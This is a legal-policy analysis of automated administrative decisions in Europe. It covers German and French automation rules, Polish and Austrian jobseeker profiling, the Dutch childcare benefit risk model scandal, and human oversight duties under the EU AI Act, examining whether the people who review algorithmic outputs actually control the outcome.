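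Suppose two claimants with identical files apply for a benefit, one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The software approves the first, adjusts its own weights overnight, and refuses the second. If nobody at the agency approved or recorded the change, the agency can't tell the second claimant which rule it applied, and she can't argue that the rule was wrong. Under the Council's reasoning, the agency could not decide claims with the Tuesday version alone, even if that version were more accurate.

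This is narrower than a ban on machine learning. A model that learned from old cases and then stayed fixed doesn't revise its own rules, and neither does one that the agency retrains every month and approves before use. The Council didn't define "validation", and a weak check would achieve little. For example, a retrained model might refuse 300 of 10,000 claims, as the old one did, and be equally accurate on average. An engineer who checks only those two figures may approve it without noticing that 120 of the 300 refusals now go to different people.

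In 2020 the Conseil constitutionnel considered how much secrecy is acceptable when people do take part in decisions. A students' union wanted to see the algorithms that universities used to sort applications. According to the official commentary, *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the Council let universities keep their detailed methods confidential, partly because a committee had to assess each application and an algorithm couldn't decide alone. But universities had to publish their criteria after the admissions round and disclose how far they had used algorithms. As with Article 15 of the GDPR, involving a person in a decision can reduce the explanation that people receive, which is unfortunate if the committee mostly follows the algorithm's ranking.

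### A benefit formula and a fraud score

Suppose a housing benefit pays 60% of the amount by which a tenant's rent exceeds a quarter of her income. A woman who earns €1,600 a month and pays €700 in rent should get €180, which is 60% of the €300 she pays above €400. Germany and France could both automate this decision. In Germany, most social benefits fall under section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which Kube treats as a parallel to section 35a. Section 31a allows full automation without separate permission if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Because the formula is fixed, it would also pass the test of discretion in section 35a.

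In France, the office would have to print the notice on the decision and explain the formula on request. The explanation would help the woman even though the rule is simple. If the office used an old income of €2,000, she would get only €120, and she could find the mistake with one line of arithmetic. The German approach works less well for her if the notice gives no reasons, because she can't see which figures the office used.

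Small changes to the benefit would lead the two laws to treat it differently. If the benefit included a supplement for a disabled child, the calculation would use health data, so the French office would need to involve an official even if the supplement were a fixed sum. Section 35a contains no such limit, although the GDPR's own rule on sensitive data still applies. If the law provided that the office "may" waive repayment of an overpaid benefit, section 35a would require an official to consider each request. The French office could write criteria in advance, such as an income below €1,100, and let software apply them. A woman with an income of €1,110 and a dying parent would get an automatic refusal and would have to appeal before anyone considered her circumstances.

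A learned fraud score is harder for both. An agency might train a model on 20,000 past investigations, give each claimant a score from 0 to 100 and want to stop payments at 80. If German law says that the agency "may" stop payments, section 35a rules out full automation. Under section 31a, a suspicion of fraud would surely be a reason for an official to handle the case. But a legislature could get around the test of discretion by requiring the agency to stop payments at a score of 80. The agency would then have no discretion, which would satisfy section 35a even if nobody understood the model. The claimant would have to rely on the GDPR, the constitution and the agency's duty to establish the facts.

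The French test deals with this case better. The agency would have to explain in detail why the woman scored 83, which is difficult if the model combines hundreds of variables. It would probably also want to keep the variables secret so that fraudsters couldn't avoid them, and under the Council's ruling that secrecy alone would prevent the software from deciding. Both problems would remain even though the model stays fixed after training.

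A limit on automating discretionary decisions helps people whose circumstances the rules didn't anticipate, and a duty to explain and control the algorithm helps people facing software that nobody can check. A legislature has little reason not to adopt both tests, since an ordinary benefit formula would easily pass them. Neither test gives much protection if the agency uses a score only to choose whom to investigate and an official then makes the decision. The claimant then depends mainly on the SCHUFA test and on whether the official really examines her file.

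### Sweden's general permission and Austria's plan

Sweden has a much simpler rule. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows an authority's decisions to be made by one official, by several together or automatically. National authorities don't need specific permission to automate, and the section doesn't exclude discretionary decisions or algorithms that are hard to explain. Authorities must still provide the ordinary procedural protections, including reasons for most decisions and a chance to appeal. But section 28 doesn't itself guarantee human intervention, so it is unclear whether it meets the requirements the CJEU set in SCHUFA.

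In Austria, by contrast, full automation is incompatible with the current general procedure act because a person must approve each written decision, according to the explanatory notes to a 2026 bill published by Parlament Österreich. The bill would add a section 18a to allow fully automated decisions, mainly to make procedures more efficient.

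## Jobseeker profiling in Poland and Austria

The German and French laws mainly concern decisions that software makes alone. Poland and Austria each built a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups but left the final decision to an official. Poland used its system for five years, and clerks rarely changed the result. Austria's never went into general use, because the employment service and the data protection authority argued for five years, largely over whether leaving the final decision to an official was enough to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR.

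### Poland's questionnaire and three profiles

From 2014, Polish labour offices had to give every unemployed person one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help the person could receive. A clerk interviewed the person using a standard questionnaire on a computer. The questionnaire measured how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to enter or return to it, according to the explanatory memorandum to a later bill, published by the Sejm, Poland's lower house. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights, each answer earned 0 to 8 points, and the software calculated the profile from the scores.

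Niklas points out in *Profiling the unemployed* that the questions sounded open but had a fixed set of answers. For example, the clerk had to pick the main obstacle to a person's return to work from a list of 22. Suppose a 52-year-old bookkeeper is out of work partly because she looks after her mother and partly because she has never used the accounting software that employers now want. If the clerk enters her caring duties as the main obstacle, the answer doesn't show that a six-week software course might get her hired.

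| Profile | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Mainly job offers, for people considered ready to work |
| II | 65% | Most programmes, including training, work placements and subsidised jobs |
| III | 33% | A few special programmes, largely aimed at social integration |

Profile III had the most serious consequences. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes the people in it as formally excluded from most of the programmes that help people into work, so the bookkeeper could not take her course if the software put her there. She had no separate appeal against the profile, and the score was hard to challenge because the ministry had not published the scoring rules, so the clerk was practically her only protection.

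### How rarely clerks changed a profile

Under the rules, the clerk made the final decision and could replace the profile the software had chosen. This power probably had a legal purpose as well as a practical one. Long before the GDPR applied, Polish data protection law barred final decisions about a person based only on computer operations on their data (Kuba and Staszewska 2022, *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych*).

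Clerks changed the software's profile in about 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016, first published October 2015) by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. At that rate, clerks would change 58 of every 10,000 profiles, about 3,300 of which would be Profile III. Even if every change had moved someone out of Profile III, clerks would have helped fewer than 2% of the people the software put there.

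The foundation found that clerks' reasons for accepting the profile included lack of time and fear of having to justify a change. Accepting it took no extra work, while changing it took time and could lead to questions from a supervisor. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same system, traces the quality of supervision to factors in the policy, the organisation, the staff's professionalism and the technology.

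These findings suggest that better training about automation bias would not have been enough, because clerks who knew that software makes mistakes would still have had too little time and a reason to keep quiet.

The 0.58% figure may slightly understate the clerks' influence, because it counts only changes to the finished profile. A clerk could also affect the score while filling in the form, by choosing which of 22 answers matched what the jobseeker said. In the bookkeeper's case, recording her lack of software skills instead of her caring duties might have produced a different profile without any override. Clerks would then have had some discretion that neither their managers nor the jobseeker could see.

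### Why the Constitutional Tribunal required a statute

In 2016 Poland's human rights ombudsman (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2016) asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review the profiling rules. The ombudsman objected that jobseekers had no adequate appeal against their profile, and that the employment act let the labour minister set important profiling rules by regulation, including those on the use of personal data. A regulation is easier to change than a statute because it does not need a vote in parliament.

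On 6 June 2018, in case K 53/16, the Tribunal unanimously accepted the second objection (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, 2018, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*). It struck down Article 34a(3c) of the employment act, which had let the minister set the rules. Under Article 51 of the constitution, only a statute may require people to disclose information about themselves, and a statute must also set out how the state collects it. Article 92 allows a minister to issue regulations only to carry out a statute that defines their scope and gives guidelines on their content. Parliament itself therefore had to make the basic choices about profiling.

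This matters because the choice of questions affected who could get help. The Panoptykon Foundation said it was discriminatory to use people's disabilities and place of residence. If those criteria had needed to be in a bill, members of parliament could have debated whether living in a remote village should count against someone.

The Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) rejected the ombudsman's argument that the constitution required a separate appeal against a profile, but it formally notified parliament and the minister of gaps in the procedure for setting profiles. The judgment did nothing to strengthen the clerks' power in practice. Parliament could have moved the questionnaire into a statute while clerks kept accepting more than 99% of its results.

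The Tribunal gave the government 12 months from the judgment's publication on 14 June 2018 before the provision lost force. Poland withdrew the system after five years of use instead of rebuilding it on a statute. Flaszyńska (2020) attributes the withdrawal mainly to the judgment, but also to an evaluation of profiling in the labour offices.

### Austria's forecast of job chances

The Austrian employment service, AMS, began developing its Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) in 2016. It piloted the system from late 2018 and planned to require advisers to use it from January 2021. Unlike the Polish questionnaire, AMAS produced a statistical forecast. It estimated the probability that a person would be in work for a certain number of days within a set future period, according to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11*).

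The model used age group, sex, country group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation, career history, the regional job market and the length of the person's current case at AMS. It then placed the person in a group with high, medium or low chances of finding work. AMS meant to concentrate its support on the middle group, since people in the top group could often find work without it.

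According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, AMS would try to place people with high chances in jobs quickly and offer people with medium chances intensive support from its full range of services. People with low chances could still use 90–95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialised training. This restriction was much milder than Profile III's, though it could still be serious for someone who needed that training to return to work.

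The adviser made the final decision about which group a jobseeker belonged in. AMAS had no data on a person's motivation, debts, addictions or housing, and it recorded education on a scale of only three levels. An adviser would interview each jobseeker, use the forecast as a starting point and decide whether it was right. If the bookkeeper had just finished a software course at her own expense, the adviser could take that into account. If she disagreed with the adviser's view of her chances, the adviser had to record her disagreement.

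### The dispute over the last word

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS with effect from 1 January 2021, unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority objected that the statute governing AMS didn't specifically provide for profiling, which creates new information about a person. It also objected that AMAS made automated decisions under Article 22. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, but considered those guidelines neither binding on AMS nor open to outside review. It argued that advisers would routinely adopt the score because AMS had shortened their consultations.

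The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and found that advisers would use AMAS as just one source of information. It based this finding largely on the guidelines, instructions and training that told advisers to question the score. The court treated the risk that advisers would accept the score anyway as a separate matter that it did not have to decide.

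The authority appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court, which waited for the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment and overturned the lower court's ruling two weeks after it, on 21 December 2023. The court rejected the authority's first objection because the statute already listed the data and described AMS's tasks clearly enough for ordinary data processing. It was much more sympathetic to the second. Since a score can itself be a decision, the question was whether AMAS largely determined the person's group and had a sufficiently serious effect on them.

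Advisers had the last word, but that did not settle whether AMAS itself made decisions, because the banks in SCHUFA also had the last word on their loans. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof reasoned that the advisers' training might show that they did not rely on the score alone, but that the score could still be decisive. The lower court had never established what other factors advisers would consider or how much weight those factors would carry, so it had to hear the case again. If AMAS did make decisions, the statute governing AMS did not authorise them.

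On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again, after examining the safeguards more closely. According to PPC Land, the court found that an interview always came before the assessment and that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score where their judgment differed. Advisers could read a detailed explanation of the classification, or ask a designated colleague in the regional office to check a doubtful classification. The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction. AMS also monitored corrections so that it could intervene if advisers simply accepted the system's results.

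The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the data protection authority could still file an extraordinary one (Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR*, 2025). The victory was of little use to AMS because it had deleted everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, losing nearly all of a development worth about €2.5 million. The head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, ruled out a revival. He said that one would probably use AI today instead of the old regression calculations (VOL.AT, *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*).

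### What formal authority proves

Both countries gave officials the authority to reject the software's result, but the Polish figures show that this authority can have little effect in practice. Polish clerks lacked time and had reason to fear the consequences of disagreeing. Austrian advisers had less reason to fear them, because AMS's monitoring looked for advisers who accepted too many results, whereas Polish clerks attracted attention by changing one. Austrian advisers also had to document the jobseeker's disagreement, which gave them less reason to side with the software to avoid paperwork.

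The Austrian court had little evidence of how advisers used AMAS in practice, because the system never became compulsory and the pilot had ended years before the ruling. The court found "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive, which is weaker than finding that they had exercised independent judgment in many real cases. The rules and training were good reasons to expect proper review, but they could not show how an adviser would behave under time pressure after a year in which the score had usually seemed sensible.

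The Polish system would probably have had trouble passing the Supreme Administrative Court's 2023 test, because Profile III closed off most programmes to the jobseekers placed in it and clerks followed the software in more than 99% of cases. AMS might have passed or failed, depending on what its advisers did after the launch. A court reviewing such a system before general use could reasonably approve the design and require the agency to return with figures after a year.

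### Was the software usually right?

Polish clerks may have made few changes because few were needed, so the low override rate doesn't by itself prove that anyone was careless.

The objection explains the whole Polish figure only if a careful official could have spotted mistakes in about 0.58% of profiles, and clerks caught almost all of them. That would be remarkably few mistakes for a questionnaire that reduced people's lives to a fixed list of answers. AMS claimed only 85% accuracy for its own model, according to the German weekly Jungle World. If the Polish software were equally accurate, it would misclassify 1,500 of every 10,000 people, and 58 overrides could correct fewer than 4% of those mistakes.

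The comparison is rough because the Austrian figure comes from a different model, and because an adviser can't spot every wrong forecast in advance. Someone with excellent prospects may fall ill the next week, for example. But even if a careful official could have spotted only 500 of the 1,500 errors, 58 changes would correct at most 12% of those 500.

It is also unclear what counted as the "right" profile in Poland. If it was the one the ministry's scoring rules produced, the software was right by definition and clerks had nothing to review. If it was the one that gave someone the most useful help, the ministry needed evidence about what happened to people afterwards. Outsiders could not easily supply that evidence. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska note in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd* that restricted access to such algorithms often makes it impossible to tell whether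 their statistical models are sound or use reliable data. Data-entry errors add to the problem, and Austria's AMS acknowledged that it could not rule them out with more than a million registered clients a year.

An agency could separate the two explanations with four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | If the software was usually right | If officials were deferring to it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials assess a random sample of people without seeing the result | They nearly always choose the same group | They choose a different group much more often than they override in normal work |
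| The agency plants obvious errors in some results | Officials correct most of them | Officials accept most of them |
| Randomly chosen offices get longer interviews and no longer require a justification for changes | The override rate hardly moves | The override rate rises |
| Where the software and an official working without it disagree, a lottery decides whose choice applies | People placed by the software do at least as well later | People placed by the official do better |

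The first test requires comparing officials with each other. If two officials disagree about 15% of jobseekers when neither sees a score, it would be unfair to count every disagreement with the software as the software's mistake. The lottery avoids this problem by measuring results instead of opinions, and it is fair enough to jobseekers when nobody knows whether the official or the software chooses better. It would still take a year or more to produce an answer.

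Both explanations could be true at once. A system may be right about 95 people in 100, and the officials who use it may have become so used to agreeing that they miss the other five. Planted errors are therefore useful even when the software is accurate.

In Poland, the evidence suggests that clerks rarely overrode the software because they deferred to it. They cited lack of time and fear of having to justify a change, which would lower the override rate however good the software was. This evidence is not conclusive, since the clerks' explanations don't show how many profiles were wrong. Neither country can now run the tests on its old system, so an agency that wants to defend a low override rate needs to collect the test evidence while its software is still in use.

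## The Dutch childcare benefit risk model

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used software to choose which childcare benefit applications officials should check by hand. An official then decided each selected case, as Polish clerks did with jobseekers' profiles. Even so, the administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Besides the model, strict repayment rules and separate fraud teams caused much of the harm, and people were involved in both.

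### From application to manual check

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of a family's childcare costs, up to 96% for the lowest incomes, and the state pays it in advance. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) completed in July 2020, gives the most detailed official account of the model. Software calculated each award and prepared a draft decision. Once a month it turned the waiting drafts into formal decisions, except for a small number that it held back for an official. It selected these partly on the basis of the risk model.

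Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The resulting scorecard gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, and the total became a risk score between 0 and 1. An employee told the AP that officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications. The benefits office said that officials in principle checked everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that. The two accounts are consistent only if no more than 100 applications in a monthly run scored above 0.8.

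The official looked at what the parent had entered and could phone her, ask for documents or invite her to the counter before approving or changing the award. But the official could not see which indicators had produced the score. The tax administration confirmed in writing that its staff did not know why the system had selected a case. The office could hold back the payment during the review. If the official cleared the parent, she received the withheld money later.

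Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives a harsher account, in which selection immediately suspended a parent's payments and the reviewing official could label her a fraudster. The AP found only that a high score could delay payment. Amnesty also describes the model as able to change its own workings without explicit programming, but the AP obtained eight scorecards from between March 2016 and April 2019, which suggests that staff retrained it from time to time. Amnesty took most of its technical description from the AP's report, so its study does not independently confirm the design.

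### Nationality as a risk indicator

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The director of the benefits office told the AP that not being Dutch raised the risk score, though never enough to produce a high score by itself. The AP could document the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax administration said it had used it since 2013. Staff removed it because it no longer helped predict errors, not because anyone had decided it was discriminatory.

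Nationality is relevant to eligibility because a foreign parent qualifies only if she lives in the Netherlands lawfully, but the model did not check whether she did. It treated a foreign parent with a valid residence permit as a greater risk than a Dutch parent with an otherwise identical application. The AP found this use of nationality unnecessary, and therefore unlawful, and also discriminatory. It reached the same two conclusions about the fraud teams' use of nationality. In a third breach, the office had kept data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which the model did not use. Its system still held such data on 1.4 million people in May 2018.

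The AP received a tip about nationality in April 2017. That July, the tax administration told the AP that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks, and the director did not correct this until April 2019. The finance ministry accepted the AP's conclusions (*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Yet in August 2021 the government argued to Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That argument is hard to accept, because the answer to the citizenship question changed the score.

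Computable reported that the AP fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The AP announced a second penalty in April 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. According to the AI Incident Database, being on the blacklist also raised a parent's risk score for childcare benefit, and an audit found that the tax authorities had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance". An official's prejudice could therefore raise a parent's risk score, and a colleague would then see the high score without an explanation.

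The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch hunt* (2022). It found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for some kind of check. That average covers several kinds of check, so it does not show how much of the difference came from the model.

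### The harm that came from elsewhere

If the model sent officials 100 files a month, they reviewed about 7,200 in six years, and some of the parents in those files only had their money delayed. Amnesty International notes that 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by mid-2021. The model probably did not select most of these parents, even allowing for extra files above the 0.8 threshold.

Many parents came to the tax administration's attention through its Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), set up in 2013 to catch people who organised benefit fraud. The parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", Tweede Kamer, 2020) examined the team's methods. When the CAF suspected a childcare agency, officials could stop the benefits of all the parents who used it before examining any of them individually. Senior officials called this the "80/20" approach because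 they assumed, without any supporting figures, that 80% of the parents were in the wrong. In one investigation, known as CAF 11, officials used this approach even after concluding that the agency had not committed fraud.

The model did not choose the CAF's cases, though the team sometimes looked up risk scores for parents it already suspected. Officials also searched by nationality. In 2014, after 120 to 150 people linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam had claimed false deductions for charitable gifts, the benefits office retrieved data on every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality. The AP found that 6,047 of these applicants had applied for childcare benefit, although the original suspicion had nothing to do with childcare.

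The recovery rules then turned small mistakes into large debts. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays 90%, or €10,800, and she owes the other €1,200 but pays only €900. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit to 90% of the €11,700 actually paid, so she would have to return €270. Under the "all-or-nothing" approach, she had to return the whole €10,800. A missing signature could have the same result. *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (2024) quotes a mother who received a demand for €125,000.

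A parent in debt could normally ask for a payment plan based on her income. If the tax administration attributed the debt to intent or gross negligence, it refused, and she had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, €450 each in the example. According to Amnesty International, the administration automatically applied this finding, without checking, to anyone who owed more than €3,000 and whom it had called a fraudster. The poorest parents received the largest benefits, so they faced the largest debts.

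No statute required the all-or-nothing approach. The Tweede Kamer committee found that the government's lawyer had advised in 2009 that each case needed individual assessment and that the law left some room for proportionate awards. He also considered the strict reading defensible, and the benefits office chose it. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the strict reading until October 2019, and the office treated those rulings as permission to continue. In 2004, ministers had also rejected the Council's advice to include a hardship clause, because exceptions would slow a service meant to run mechanically.

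The committee blamed the administration, the legislature and the courts for violating basic principles of the rule of law. But parliament had excluded risk profiles and the role of junior officials from the committee's remit, so its report cannot be used to determine how much of the harm began with a high risk score.

### Why the officials did not prevent it

In 2020 the AP concluded that the model fell outside Article 22 of the GDPR because an official reviewed the high-risk applications. That conclusion looks doubtful because, under the AP's own 2024 advice, the official should know how a selection rule works. A delayed payment can also affect a family significantly, especially if the benefit covers 96% of its childcare costs. The five tests of meaningful review show more precisely where the officials' involvement fell short.

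An official could approve or change an award, so the arrangement passed the authority test for the application itself. But if she found a real mistake, however small, she could do little to limit the consequences under the recovery policy. There is also no sign that reviewers could suspend the model if they suspected a general fault.

The arrangement clearly failed to give officials the information they needed to review a flagged file. They knew that the system had flagged it but not why, so they could not check whether the suspicion was justified. Officials who don't know what caused a score may look at the file with fresh eyes, and Canada's immigration department keeps its fraud tool's output from the officers who decide applications for this reason. The Dutch officials, however, already knew that the file was under suspicion. The office also refused to tell many parents which document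 was missing.

There is little evidence on how much time reviewers had. The office matched the number of selected files to its staff, and 100 a month is not many for a national agency, so reviewers may have had more time than Polish clerks. Time was a greater problem for the parents, who waited for their money during the check. In the CAF cases, officials also took far too long to deal with objections.

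*Competence.* Officials presumably knew the benefit rules, but they could hardly learn how the model tended to fail, because they never saw why it had given a particular score. A reviewer who cleared 20 foreign parents in a row might have noticed the pattern in the files, but she couldn't have traced it to the citizenship indicator.

The benefits office received €25 million for extra checks and had to earn it back every year by preventing wrongful payments. Managers worked to this target until 2019. In 2013 the responsible minister and two senior officials also told staff in person that they wanted a harder line on fraud. It is unclear whether anyone was penalised for being lenient, but a reviewer who cleared a parent did not help meet the target.

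### Warnings that went nowhere

Staff saw the harm, and some reported it. The Tweede Kamer committee traced several of these warnings. In August 2013 officials at the social affairs ministry told their minister, Lodewijk Asscher, that full recovery seemed a very severe punishment for parents who had not known the rules. In late 2014 tax officials warned Eric Wiebes, the junior finance minister, that the all-or-nothing approach could cause parents serious financial trouble, and proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. Wiebes agreed and offered to raise it with Asscher if their officials could not settle the matter. The social affairs officials resisted, but Wiebes forgot about his offer and nobody reminded him.

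In 2015 the tax administration's leaders noted that they should tell politicians about the 20% of parents whom the group approach might wrongly hit. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared. In March 2017 a specialist who coordinated technical questions for the benefits office told its managers in a memo that the office had made mistakes in the CAF 11 case and should compensate the parents. Nobody told Wiebes, and that September, in an answer he later called idiotic, he informed parliament that there was no sign of unnecessary harm to parents.

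None of these warnings concerned the model, perhaps because the people who handled its files could not see the indicators, while anyone who handled a recovery could see a family owing thousands of euros over a missing signature. The warnings also show the limits of relying on conscientious staff, since a reviewer who can change one outcome may be unable to change the policy behind many others. Here, the people who could change the policy either did not hear the warnings or did not act on them.

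### What a duty to include a person could have reached

| Failure | Would a duty to include a person have helped? | What had to change |
|---|---|---|
| Officials did not know why the model had selected a file | Yes, if the duty included access to the reasons | The information given to reviewers |
| The office held back payments before an official had finished checking | Yes, if review had to come before any consequence | The order of the process |
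| Citizenship raised the risk score | Hardly, because reviewers saw individual files | The indicator itself, with tests for discrimination |
| Officials stopped benefits for whole groups of parents | Only if the duty required individual assessment, since people already made these decisions | The CAF's working methods |
| A small mistake cost a parent the whole year's benefit | No | The recovery policy and its acceptance by the courts |
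| Parents above a fixed amount lost the right to a payment plan | Yes, if an official had to establish intent in each case | The €3,000 rule |
| The office had to recover the cost of its checks | No | The budget agreement |

The all-or-nothing policy is the clearest case against relying on human review alone. In the example above, even a perfectly careful official would have confirmed that €300 was missing and then reclaimed €10,800, and better information about the risk score would not have changed the outcome.

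A hardship clause would have made the review much more useful, because the reviewer could have acted on what she learned about the family. But it would not have guaranteed a better result. The officials who searched for Ghanaian applicants had wide discretion, and they used it to extend suspicion to more people.

### What has changed

The most important reform changed how much parents had to repay. On 25 December 2019 the government replaced the all-or-nothing approach with awards proportionate to the childcare costs a parent had paid. After the first inquiry it also introduced a lump-sum payment for victims, set out in the documents attached to Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021). Wrongly accused parents were to receive at least €30,000, although some faced years of delay.

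A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy and public services more widely, published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), in February 2024 (Tweede Kamer, 2024). A separate committee examined what happened to affected children whom the authorities had removed from their homes. Its report, *Erfenis van onrecht* (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, 2025), describes lasting damage to the children's relationships with their parents.

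The Dutch data protection authority (AP) set out the stricter expectations for human review in its 2024 advice and 2025 guidance. The advice's central condition is a meaningful review before the selection has any consequences. The old childcare model would have failed this condition because its reviewers did not know why a case had been selected.

Practice seems to have changed more slowly. In its annual report for 2023, the AP warned that government agencies still widely used ill-considered algorithms that discriminated against citizens, and that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). The AP has since issued further advice and guidance, which agencies may have started to follow.

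## Human oversight of public high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

If an agency launched a system like the Dutch childcare benefit model in 2028, it would be high-risk under the EU AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The provider, which develops or supplies the system, would have to design it so that people could understand, override and stop it. The benefits office, as the deployer, would have to assign competent staff to do this. But the Act would not require an official to decide each application. It requires people to check every case only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions.

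### Which public uses are high-risk

The Act classifies most public systems by their intended purpose, and Annex III lists the high-risk purposes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the list as exhaustive, so software that allocates parking permits falls outside it even if it works badly.

| Area | Main public uses on the list | A nearby use that is not high-risk |
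|---|---|---|
| Benefits and services | Assessing who is eligible for essential benefits and services; granting, reducing, stopping or reclaiming them; ranking emergency calls | Finding the legal provisions that apply to a claim |
| Policing | Estimating the risk that a person will offend or become a victim; lie detection; assessing evidence; profiling people in an investigation | Locating a car by its number plate |
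| Migration | Lie detection; assessing the risk a traveller poses; helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice | Helping a court to research facts and law or apply the law to a case | Removing names from judgments |
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely; inferring sensitive traits; recognising emotions | Confirming that a traveller's face matches her passport |
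| Education | Deciding on admission; marking; assessing the right level of education; detecting cheating in tests | Sorting applications by the school year the pupil would enter |

The list also covers private firms acting on an authority's behalf, so a city cannot avoid these rules by hiring a company to assess benefit claims. Being on the list does not make a system lawful, so a police force that wants to use an AI lie detector must still check whether national law allows it.

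Annex III treats some similar systems differently. It has no entry for ordinary tax administration, and a recital excludes tax authorities' administrative work from law enforcement. The selection rules for Dutch tax returns would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk duties. The same administration's childcare benefit model would be subject to them because it helped decide whether parents got a benefit. Austria's jobseeker forecast would probably be high-risk too, if support in finding work counts as an essential public service.

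### Rules written by people, and national security

The Act covers only AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce an output. Under recital 12, that definition excludes software that automatically carries out rules defined solely by people. A program that calculates a housing benefit from rent and income is therefore outside the Act. The Polish jobseeker questionnaire would probably have been outside it too, because the ministry fixed the points for each answer.

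This exclusion is hard to justify given the harm such software can do. A European version of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which needed no machine learning, could fall outside the AI Act, while a more accurate model trained on past cases would need human oversight. Canada's directive and Article 22 of the GDPR make no such distinction.

Other cases are borderline. Suppose analysts train a model on 20,000 old claims and find that frequent changes of address are associated with fraud. A programmer then writes this into the benefits software as a fixed rule. The finished program only executes a rule, but a model found the rule, so it is doubtful that people alone defined it. An agency that wanted to avoid the Act would have reason to argue that people alone did define it.

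Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are also outside the Act. Because the use must be exclusive, if an intelligence service shares its risk-scoring software with the ordinary police, the Act covers the police use. Research and testing before launch are also exempt, but tests in real-world conditions are not, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

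### The Article 6(3) filter

A system on the Annex III list can still leave the high-risk class through Article 6(3), which the Commission calls a filter. The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned visa documents into text and filing them in fixed folders.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for example by flagging a contradiction in a completed decision.
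- It compares finished decisions with earlier ones to find unusual patterns, and does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by showing an official the relevant law and internal guidance.

Systems that profile people, as the GDPR defines profiling, cannot use the filter. Almost any fraud score for benefit claimants is therefore excluded from it, and so is a system like Canada's visitor visa triage.

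The European Commission also reads the four conditions narrowly. Software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or scores them, does more than a narrow procedural task because it affects how an official approaches the case. A specific recommendation is never merely preparatory, so a housing benefit system that displayed "refuse: probable undeclared income" would be high-risk even if an official decided every claim. An AI version of Chinook that only rearranged an applicant's details might pass the filter, but one that also displayed risk indicators would probably fail it.

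Under the draft, a person's participation doesn't change what a system is for, so it doesn't take the system out of the high-risk class. It can help to show that the software's task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider can't get an exemption just by adding an official who has to click "approve". An agency that adds a real reviewer may therefore escape Article 22 of the GDPR, but it keeps its duties under the AI Act.

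The draft also covers providers who split a system into harmless-looking parts. For example, one module might extract a claimant's income, another compare it with tax records and a third rank the differences. The Commission would assess the three together if their joint output materially influences the decision.

The weak point is that the provider makes the assessment. If it concludes that the system passes the filter, the duty of human oversight no longer applies to the provider or the public body. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, can reclassify the system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But the July 2026 amendment removed two items from the registration form in Annex VIII, including the short summary of why the system isn't high-risk. The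 public entry still names the condition the provider relies on, which gives a benefits office or a journalist little basis for judging whether the provider was right.

This interpretation comes from draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, after missing the Act's deadline of 2 February. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance company's guide, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December. Even the final guidelines won't bind the courts, though the authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

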